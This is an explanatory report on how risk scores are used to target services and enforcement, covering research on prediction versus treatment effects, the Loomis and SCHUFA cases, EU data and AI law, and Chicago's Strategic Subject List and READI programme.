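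A clearer case is an American programme that scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to use job and training services. Liu and colleagues review a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, whose model predicted this better than earlier ones. Yet its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a more accurate score would not have directed the services to the people who would gain most from them.

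The problem grows when there are several kinds of help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a college that wants to stop students dropping out. Some students work too many hours because they are short of money, and need financial aid. Others never learned the calculus their course requires, and need tutoring. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a student with either problem drops out, and the college can fix only one problem per student.

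If a quarter of students lack money, a quarter lack calculus, and the two problems are unrelated, then of 160 students, 90 have neither problem, 30 lack only money, 30 lack only calculus, and 10 lack both. A perfect prediction would flag all 70 who will drop out. If the college tutors all of them, it saves the 30 who lack only calculus and wastes 40 places on students who lack money. A test that flagged only those 30 would save the same number and waste no places, but it would predict dropping out poorly because it would miss the other 40. Liu and colleagues ranked three measurements of this kind and found that the order by usefulness for action was the reverse of the order by accuracy.

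They also prove that in any model where every factor is either good or bad, predicting the outcome is the best single guide to action only if one action works for everybody. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows how each factor affects the outcome, which agencies rarely do, but whether one action works for everybody is still a useful test. An overdose-reversal drug nearly passes, because it can save a patient whether the overdose came from treating pain or from addiction. Stopping a prescription fails, because it might protect one patient and push another towards street drugs. Someone has to look at the individual case, as staff at American veterans' hospitals do when they review patients with high opioid risk scores.

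### When prediction is enough

Economists and computer scientists have also made a good case for relying on prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather and everyone knows what they do.

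They express the difference in an equation. Let *X* be the action, *Y* the outcome and *π* the payoff:

d*π*/d*X* = ∂*π*/∂*X* + (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The term ∂*π*/∂*X* is the action's direct value at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast. The product (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*) is the value the action adds by changing the rain, and estimating it requires evidence about cause and effect. Only the forecast matters for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the rain and ∂*Y*/∂*X* is therefore zero. A rain dance has no value apart from any effect on the rain, so ∂*π*/∂*X* is zero.

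Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their real example. The operation relieves pain for the rest of a patient's life, but recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who is about to die of something else. The benefits are well known, and the main uncertainty is how long the patient will live. The study covered 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, who had the surgery in 2010. Of these patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died in that period.

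They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. Nearly four patients would wait in pain for each futile operation avoided, so even with a good prediction, someone still has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm and expense of futile surgery.

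Kleinberg and colleagues also treat bail decisions and the selection of high-risk young people for support programmes as prediction problems. The argument is strong for bail if the alternative to release is jail. A jailed defendant cannot rob a shop, so no one needs an experiment to find out whether detention prevents robberies during that time. But the judge does not know whether the defendant would commit a robbery if released.

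The argument can also apply to help. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues describe a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash support. If the money helps so much that differences between people hardly matter, prediction is enough. Liu and colleagues also accept that an agency may have good moral reasons to put the worst-off first, even if others would gain more.

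Laufer objects to applying the umbrella argument to criminal justice. The argument covers only the time a person is locked up, but his Philadelphia data suggested that locking people up can also affect what they do after release. The argument is even weaker for most support programmes, because a mentor may change one teenager's life and make no difference to another's.

The immediate effect of detaining someone is much easier to foresee than the effect of giving them a job or a counsellor. An agency that has only risk scores may therefore find it easier to argue for detention than for help, even where help would do more good.

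### Learning effects from old records

The most practical defence of risk scores is that treatment effects are hard to estimate. A randomised trial is the best way to estimate them, but agencies usually have only records of past decisions. To estimate effects from these records, researchers have to assume that they contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If a caseworker acted because a mother seemed frightened, but did not record this, the estimate may be wrong.

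Researchers also need similar people who received different responses. If officers visited everyone with a score above 400, the records contain no comparable people who were not visited. The usual methods also assume that the response one person receives does not affect anyone else. That is doubtful for shootings, because persuading one man to leave a feud may save someone else's life.

But old records can distort ordinary risk scores too. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests whether language models allow for this problem when they write prediction software. It gives the example of calls to child welfare agencies. Staff want to know how likely another report about the child is if they take no action, but the recorded outcomes partly reflect what staff did in those cases.

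An agency might face 100 similar families, each with a 40% risk of a bad outcome without help. If it helps 80 of them and cuts their risk to 10%, the records will show about 16 bad outcomes, 8 among the families it helped and 8 among the other 20. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 16%, and the agency might conclude that such families no longer need the help that lowered their risk. Training the model only on the families left alone would avoid this mistake, but only if the records include the agency's reasons for leaving them alone. Even predicting what will happen if nobody acts therefore requires assumptions about cause and effect when somebody usually has acted.

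*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tests both approaches. Choosing people by risk tended to do more good than choosing them at random, which supports the common practice. Choosing them by estimated treatment effect did better still, even when gaps in the data somewhat biased the estimates. The exception was when policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people, however little those people gained. Part of the advantage came from simulating more accurate estimates than agencies can easily get now. According to the study, risk scores are popular partly because they are easier to learn from data.

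The comparison judges each approach only by its effect on people's welfare. That is reasonable for allocating places on a voluntary programme, where nobody loses anything by saying no. It is a much weaker basis for choosing whom to detain, because it ignores whether the person has done anything to deserve detention.

For better estimates to help, decision-makers also have to use them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which some caseworkers received software that used estimated treatment effects to recommend the most effective job programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored its recommendations.

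## Who decides what a flag triggers

Those caseworkers made the final decision about each jobseeker, but other people had already decided which job programmes existed and what the software would recommend. The response to most flags depends on several people in a similar way, and the flagged person may meet only one of them.

| Who | What they decide | Who can usually see it | Who can usually contest it |
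|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The outcome label and the inputs | The agency, though often only in part | The agency, when it buys or renews the software |
| Agency head | The threshold and the usual response above it | Staff, and the public if the agency publishes its rules | Elected officials, watchdogs and courts |
| Budget holder | Which services exist and how many places they have | Anyone who reads the budget | Elected officials and voters |
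| Front-line worker | Whether to follow the usual response in one case | A supervisor, if the worker records the reason | The flagged person, if someone tells them about the flag |
| Second agency | What to do with a flag that someone else created | Its own staff | The flagged person, often only after a penalty |

### From the developer to the second agency

The people who use a risk score cannot undo the developer's choice of label from the score alone. Chicago's researchers counted victims and offenders together, so commanders could not use the score to tell them apart. An agency can ask what the label is, but a developer who treats the formula as a trade secret may refuse to say how much each fact counts toward the score. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, warned that off-the-shelf models can contain value judgements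 that deserve the same public notice and comment as a new policy.

The head of the agency sets the threshold and usually a default rule, which determines what happens after a flag unless someone overrides it. For example, the default for the highest-scoring calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline is an investigation. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 families and staff override the default in one case out of ten. If the default is to investigate, 900 families face an investigation. Changing only the default, to an offer of help, would reduce that number to 100 if staff always investigated when they overrode it.

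Budget holders can move a threshold without discussing it. Veale reviewed a plan to offer intensive support to 240 families a year, starting at a hospital where about 6,000 mothers give birth annually. If the county scored all 6,000, the threshold would be at the top 4%. If it then halved the budget, the threshold would rise to the top 2%, and a family in the top 3% would no longer be offered support, although its risk had not changed.

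Money also determines which responses are possible. A police department already employs people who can make arrests, but it may need a new grant to pay for counsellors. If the grant runs out and the scoring continues, officers may be the only people left to respond.

Front-line workers decide what happens in individual cases. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because they have too many cases and their rules leave room for judgement. Veale draws on Lipsky and sees good reasons to keep some of that freedom. A social worker who has visited a family may know something that isn't in any database. But Veale also points to evidence that statistical predictions are generally more accurate than human ones, and that staff have prejudices of their own.

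An override can also make the response harsher, as when Utah's judges demanded cash bail from defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Workers may have a reason to err on the harsher side. If a caseworker closes a flagged case and the child is later hurt, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she opens an unneeded investigation, the family suffers most of the harm. An agency can look for this tendency by counting how many overrides make the response harsher and how many make it milder.

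A flag may reach a second agency without the reasons behind it. A hospital might mark a man as "high risk" to get him a counsellor. A detective who sees only those two words cannot tell what the hospital was worried about or how old the score is. The law also requires some sharing, such as when a clinician has a duty to warn a person whom a patient has threatened.

Information about a family's score can spread even when an agency shares no scores. Veale noted that if only high-scoring families can get a service, anyone who learns that a family receives it also learns the lowest score the family could have. Families who accept help also spend more time with staff who can refer them to child protection. Veale acknowledged that this is true of any protective service, but he recommended that the county check whether scoring led to more referrals and more data collection. He also wanted another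 way into the programme, such as a health worker's judgement, so that a family with few records could still get help.

### *State v. Loomis*

The violence scores that Stevenson and Slobogin examined in Florida came from COMPAS, a tool that one group of decision-makers in Wisconsin took over from another. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. One part of a COMPAS report lists needs, such as housing, work and addiction treatment. The other gives three scores from one to ten, for misconduct before trial, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending.

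Probation and parole departments were the first to use such tools. As states looked for ways to reduce reoffending, judges began to see the results too. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for its officers statewide in 2012, and the results appeared in the background reports that judges read before sentencing. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Louisiana allowed some courts to do so.

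Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them. Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS scales.

The background report said the scores were meant to identify people who could benefit from programmes and to show what their supervision should address. It also warned against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The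 sentences totalled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

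The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeal. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests, and argue that the score was wrong. Checking the answers would help him correct a false entry, but it would not tell him how much the 12 arrests had raised his score. The court agreed that COMPAS could identify only high-risk groups rather than individuals, but thought the score could still help a judge who weighed it with other facts. It accepted the use of sex in the score because men reoffend more often than women on average, and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both.

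The court allowed judges to use the score as one factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and give five warnings:

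- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no one has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
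- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. Suppose two defendants are both likely to go to prison, and the judge diverts one because of a low score. The score has then helped decide which of the two goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. But a judge's written reasons may not show whether the judge considered the score or relied on it.

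The judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. That may well be true, but nobody can repeat the hearing to find out. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, which gives a rough way to check whether they are exercising judgement, but the court set no similar check for judges.

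Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

### Limits on reusing data

In Europe, Loomis's lawyers could also have asked why the authorities had collected the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation.

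The principle still allows data to be reused for a compatible purpose. To judge compatibility, an organisation must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the person. A hospital that collected data to offer a patient counselling would struggle to show that using it to help arrest the patient was compatible. But national or EU law can authorise an incompatible use where this is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as preventing crime, so the decision may pass from the hospital to a legislature.

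Purpose limitation is weaker inside a police force. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, lets police use data collected for one law enforcement purpose for another if the law authorises it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. Preventing a shooting and investigating one are both law enforcement purposes. A force that moved someone from a list of likely victims to a list of suspects would still have to justify the change, but it would not have to show that the change fit the original purpose.

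Britain kept purpose limitation in its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU. Its data protection regulator has taken action against London's police over a list called the Gangs Matrix. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made some reuse easier by listing purposes that automatically count as compatible with the original one, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. The organisation must still show that the reuse is necessary and otherwise lawful. But if medical confidentiality allowed it, a hospital could send the same flag to a social worker, citing safeguarding, and to a detective, citing crime prevention.

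### When producing a score is itself a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR also generally bars organisations from relying solely on automated means to make decisions that significantly affect people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether this rule covers a company that only produces a score. It was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

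SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman known in the case as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighed them. It also said the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

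The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would have no duty to explain its method, and the bank, which did not know the method, could not explain it.

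Under the ruling, a company like SCHUFA may produce such a score only if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must at least let the person give their view, challenge the decision and have a human review it. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores families for a child welfare agency. If the agency investigates nearly every family above the threshold, the company's score could count as the decision, and parents could demand an explanation from the company. If caseworkers often override the score, the ruling probably would not apply. Override records could therefore be legal evidence as well as a management tool. But the ruling doesn't specify how often staff must depart from a score, and an agency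 might encourage a few token overrides to avoid the rule.

Northpointe and SCHUFA both kept their formulas secret and left the final decision to someone else. Wisconsin's court responded by warning the judge who reads the score, whereas the EU's court made the company that produces the score answerable to the person it describes. The European approach is more useful to that person. However, police work comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, which has its own rule on automated decisions, so the EU ruling applies there only by analogy. The ruling also does not bind British courts. Britain's 2025 Act lets organisations make many significant decisions entirely by computer if they tell the person and offer a human review, although it keeps stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

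### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software according to its purpose. Annex III lists the uses that make software "high-risk", which means its developers and users must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. For police, the list separates software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, in point 6(a), from software that assesses the risk of offending or reoffending, in point 6(d). A combined label like Chicago's "party to violence" would seem to fall under both.

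The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain why software that predicts who may become a victim of crime is on the high-risk list. It can protect people, but if it works badly or police misuse it, it can also expose them to surveillance, welfare checks and stigma. A score that is too low can leave someone without protection.

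A victim risk score can also lead to a sanction against someone else. For example, the European Commission's victim risk category includes software that helps courts decide on restraining orders in domestic abuse cases. These orders protect one person by restricting another.

The Act classifies a system by the purpose its developer states. A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person approve each result. Nor can it avoid them by splitting a product into one part that scores people and another that recommends actions, if the two together influence the decision. But point 6(a) covers only systems meant for law enforcement bodies or those acting on their behalf. A hospital's own score for patients with gunshot wounds would fall outside it, although other parts of the Act might apply.

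Article 5 goes further and bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction comes solely from profiling the person or assessing their personality. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official examples, includes a tool that scores detained young suspects on their chance of reoffending. The tool is high-risk but lawful because facts link the suspects to a crime and officials also weigh other information.

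There is no similar ban on predicting victims. A police force could lawfully use a profile alone to predict that a nineteen-year-old will be shot. But a list of likely victims may also include unusually many future suspects, as Heller and colleagues' list did. A force that used such a list to predict who would offend could break the ban, which covers using a system as well as selling one. It would be much harder to prove that officers had started paying closer attention to the people on the list.

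Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules for enforcing that ban |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for Annex III uses, including police scores for victims and offenders (originally 2 August 2026) |
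| 2 August 2028 | The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The European Union's *Article 111* (2024) already contained the 2030 deadline before the amendment. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* confirms that the deadline concerns systems already in use, so it matters for existing police software. A police force that uses a victim score today must obey the ban and data protection law, but it may have more than three years before it must meet the high-risk requirements.

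### What American law offers instead

The United States has no general law limiting the use of personal data to the purpose it was collected for. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share personal records, with exceptions for law enforcement, but it does not cover city police departments. Some narrower laws are strict. Prosecutors, for example, generally need a patient's consent or a court order before they can use records from a federally assisted addiction treatment programme against the patient.

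Due process gives people the most protection in formal hearings. Loomis had a lawyer, a copy of his scores and a right to appeal. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine corrections decisions. If officers visit someone at home because of a score, that person may have no hearing at which to object and may never learn that the score exists.

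An agency can also limit how it uses a score. Veale recommended that Allegheny County pledge to use its family support score only for voluntary services, and never to start an investigation. Journalists and elected officials can hold the agency to a public pledge, but a later director may be able to withdraw it, and a family may not be able to enforce it in court.

### Is a score neutral?

SCHUFA's claim that it only supplied information is one side of a wider dispute. On this view, a risk score is like a blood pressure reading and contains no instruction about what to do, so lawmakers should regulate the response, not the score. Withholding a score does not make a person safer, and it may leave a likely victim without a warning. Officials without a score will still make decisions, and they may rely on hunches that nobody can audit. The Wisconsin Supreme Court shared this worry, noting that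 judges had often chosen treatment and supervision by intuition.

Some critics reply that the score itself is not neutral. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is a mistake to assume that data, predictive models or algorithmic decisions are neutral. It gives the example of Breeze, a dating app whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that the company had a duty to act. The paper supports the point that developers build choices into a score, but it is about discrimination law and does not show what police will do with one.

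Other critics would object even to a perfectly accurate score. They argue that an enforcement body that holds a score will use it for enforcement, whatever the score's original purpose. A detective who knows that a man is near the top of a list cannot forget it when he next stops the man's car. A commander may fear the blame if officers leave a high-scoring man alone and he then kills someone. If the department has many officers and few counsellors, it is easier to send an officer.

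The known cases mostly support these critics. Chicago's police treated their first list of likely homicide victims as a list of "persons of interest". In Loomis's case, the prosecutor asked the judge to use the score in sentencing despite the written warning that came with it. READI Chicago used its list only to offer help, but it also withheld the list from the police, so it does not show that rules about the response alone would have been enough.

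However, these cases attracted attention partly because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often a score is used only for its original purpose. A better test would compare people just above and just below a threshold. Suppose police offer services to everyone who scores 400 or more. People who score 399 and 401 should have almost the same risk. If those at 401 have many more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession, which police find more often when they look harder, the flag is probably leading to more enforcement. If arrests are about equal and more people at 401 receive services, that would support the view that rules about how to respond to a flag can work.

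Officers who see everyone's exact score might treat 399 and 401 alike, so this comparison would miss any effect the scores had on them. To measure that effect, a city could show the scores to police in randomly chosen districts, under a strict rule that they may only offer services. In the other districts, only a hospital programme would get the scores. If arrests for minor offences were higher where the police had the scores, the rule would not be enough, and the city would have reason to keep the scores from the police. If there were no difference, the case for leaving the scores with the police would be much stronger, especially if more people accepted help in the districts where police had them.

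## Policing: lists used for services and for arrests

Chicago has tried two very different responses to the risk of gun violence. In 2013, its police department sent commanders a list of people at high risk and mostly let the commanders decide what to do. From 2017, a group of charities offered men at similar risk a paid job and therapy, and gave the police no information about them. The programmes differed in too many ways to compare directly, but researchers measured what happened to the people in both.

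### The 2013 pilot

Police headquarters sent the first version of the Strategic Subject List to the city's 22 districts on 26 March 2013. Each district was supposed to get the names of the 20 local people with the highest scores, plus anyone whose estimated risk of being killed was more than 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names based on police intelligence, and the resulting list had 426 people.

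Headquarters gave commanders little guidance. According to Saunders and colleagues, it told them to use the department's existing gang programmes where possible, but otherwise expected them to choose a suitable response for each person. Commanders were supposed to account for their progress at regular performance meetings. The researchers watched 48 presentations at these meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of the presentations.

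When senior officers did give advice, it was mostly about enforcement. They suggested letting patrol officers make the first contact with people on the list, or using the teams that track down fugitives to find them. They also suggested that commanders stop arresting these people for minor offences, since those arrested would be released at once, and look for ways to detain them for longer.

Most districts only increased police contact with people on the list. Seven sent officers to look for people at home or elsewhere, ten told officers to approach people on the list if they noticed them, and five did both. Only one district arranged visits that combined a formal warning with an offer of services, and fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived there. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether any of them received a service. Their study therefore mainly tests the effect of extra police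 attention.

### What happened to the people on the list

The police department refused to choose people at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one past arrest link to a homicide victim of the kind the model counted. Most were at much lower risk than the people on the list, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, past arrests, earlier contact with the police and risk score. After weighting, the group had an effective sample size of about 273 people.

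The table compares the two groups over the following year. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the list had no effect.

| Outcome | Ratio, people on the list to comparison group | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
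| Stopped or spoken to by police, with a written record | 1.48 | 0.007 |

People on the list had more contact with the police but were not measurably safer. They were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this figure is based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group.

The department explained these arrests by telling the researchers that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. One of the researchers, John Hollywood, said that the programme "just got lost" among the department's other projects until police needed to find suspects, Fortune (2016) reported. The statistics are consistent with the department's explanation, because the extra contact with officers on the street did not account for the extra arrests.

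The attention may also have provoked more violence. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews, but they could not rule it out, partly because the records gave no date for the shooting in four of the nine arrests. The list may also have had no effect on arrests. Headquarters had used intelligence to choose some of the names, and if it favoured men whom detectives already suspected, those men would probably have been arrested anyway. The comparison could not adjust for suspicions missing from the data.

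If detectives used the list to catch people who had shot someone, that benefited the victims and their families. Saunders and colleagues accept that the pilot may have improved justice in this way. But any such improvement came from treating people as suspects when the model had picked them out as likely victims, and the pilot did nothing measurable to protect them.

The list did not make the city as a whole safer either. After it came out, homicides fell by about four a month, but the researchers found similar falls when they ran the analysis as if the list had come out several months earlier, so the decline had already begun. The list was also too short to make much difference. Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on it, so saving all three would have reduced the total by less than 1%.

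### Robert McDaniel

The visits that combined a warning with services took place in Austin, on Chicago's West Side. *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, an August 2013 Chicago Tribune article by Gorner, describes one of them. The district commander, Barbara West, visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel unannounced. She told him that she had a folder on him, that she knew his best friend had been killed the year before, and that he could be killed too. She also warned him that he would face the consequences if he committed any more crimes. A criminal justice specialist who came with her offered people on the list job training, addiction counselling and help with housing.

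McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction. Gorner thought McDaniel was probably on the list because police had once arrested him on a marijuana charge with a childhood friend who was later shot dead. McDaniel was offended, but he had a small daughter and another child on the way, and he was considering the offer of help. He also worried that his neighbours had seen the police and would think he was an informer.

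The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) gives McDaniel's account of what happened next. Officers began to hang around the shop where he worked and question his managers about him. They had the shop's safe opened, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. Friends stopped speaking to him. He talked to reporters and a documentary crew to try to clear his name, but the cameras made his neighbours more suspicious. Some men he knew asked him whether he was an informer. A day or two later, someone shot him in the knee from a car. In August 2020, two gunmen shot him again in an alley near his home. McDaniel believes he was shot both times because people thought he was working with the police.

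The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, because the department releases them only to people who can give an exact date, which McDaniel could not remember. A surveillance video shows the second. Nobody has established why either happened, and a defender of the list could say that it was right about him. His fear of being seen with the police was reasonable even if he would have been shot anyway, and he had described it to Gorner before anyone attacked him.

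The warning also seems to have made McDaniel unwilling to accept help. In the summer of 2020, he again met one of the men who had come to his door in 2013, a former prisoner who now helps people find work. The man offered to help him, but McDaniel refused. He associated the help with the people who had put him on the list, and told The Verge, "I can't trust them."

Doing nothing also carried risks. Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old from the South Chicago neighbourhood, was on the list too. He had survived a shooting in 2008, and police had once arrested him together with a man who was shot dead in March 2013. In August 2013, someone killed Herring as he walked home from a party. By then, according to Gorner, Austin was the only neighbourhood where police had told people they were on the list.

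### Why Chicago ended the programme

The number of visits grew. By 2016, police officers, social workers and community leaders had visited more than 1,300 people with high scores, according to a New York Times report quoted by Upturn. The scores also came to be used for purposes other than the visits. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Some senior officers wrongly believed that the scores were only for the visits.

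Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 they also appeared in arrest reports. Prosecutors sometimes received them, as did the county sheriff, who used them partly for a voluntary programme that taught people in jail to manage anger and resolve conflicts. These agencies got no rules for using the scores, and nobody monitored their use. Police staff even told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

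The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble for two years during that period kept the same score. Officers also did not always understand who was on the list. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of members and associates at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang.

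These problems would have justified stopping, but money seems to have mattered at least as much. Federal grants of $3.8 million had paid for the models, and the last grant ran out in September 2019. The department had no plan to continue without the grants and had never obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. It shut the programme down on 1 November. The Verge attributes the decision to bad publicity. Officers continued the warning visits but chose whom to visit by other means.

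### READI Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, began in August 2017, after homicides in the city had risen by 60% in a year. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran it with local organisations in five of the most violent neighbourhoods. Participants could work almost 30 hours a week for up to 18 months. They started with jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals, which paid $11 an hour in the programme's early days. They could then move on to better-paid work.

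Participants went to a 90-minute group session of cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week and received a $25 gift card for each session. This therapy teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that get them into trouble and to practise other responses. For example, a man who assumes that anyone who stares at him wants a fight might learn to consider other explanations before he reacts.

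READI was a supportive response. Men who dropped out could return, and staff tried to bring people back even after violence at work.

Bhatt and colleagues tested READI in a randomised trial with 2,456 men, half of whom received an offer to join. The men's average age was 25, 98% had been arrested, and 35% had already been shot. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shooting injuries or homicides for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. Of the men who received an offer, 55% started the programme.

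The researchers chose their main measure of READI's effect in advance. It gave equal weight to being shot or killed, being arrested for a shooting or homicide, and being arrested for other serious violence. READI had no detectable effect on this measure. Participants scored 0.049 standard deviations lower than men in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26).

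The three parts of the measure did not all move in the same direction:

| Outcome over 20 months | Estimated change per 100 participants | *p*-value, adjusted for testing three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shot or killed | 1.3 fewer (12%) | 0.8 |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 2.2 fewer (65%) | 0.13 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 0.6 more (11%) | 0.7 |

Only the fall in arrests for shootings and homicides is notable. Taken alone, it has a *p*-value of 0.05, but the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one will look impressive by chance. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of violence because Chicago's police solve so few shootings. Participants may have shot fewer people, or police may have caught fewer of the participants who shot someone.

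Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society, as they had planned from the start. READI looked much better on this measure because shootings and homicides cost far more than other crimes. It saved an estimated $182,000 to $916,000 per participant (*p* = 0.03), between 4 and 18 times what the program cost. This estimate is relevant to a city deciding how to spend its money, but it depends heavily on a small number of very costly events.

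### Who chose the men mattered

READI found its participants in three ways. An algorithm picked the men with the highest risk scores. Outreach workers referred men they knew from the neighbourhood. Other men came from jail or were on parole. This third group was the smallest because its recruitment started late and was cut short by the pandemic.

| Referral route | Started the programme | Effect on shootings and homicides |
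|---|---|---|
| Outreach workers | 78% | 79% fewer arrests and 43% fewer victimisations |
| Algorithm | 37% | No comparable fall |
| Jail or prison release | 60% | No comparable fall, in a small group |

The results for men referred by outreach workers are the strongest evidence in READI's favour. The fall in arrests is unlikely to be chance even after adjustment for multiple tests (*p* = 0.03), and the fall in victimisations is nearly as convincing (*p* = 0.08). UChicago Crime Lab (2023) reports 3.3 fewer arrests and 5.6 fewer victimisations for every 100 participants. Before seeing any results, the researchers had also planned to compare the three referral routes.

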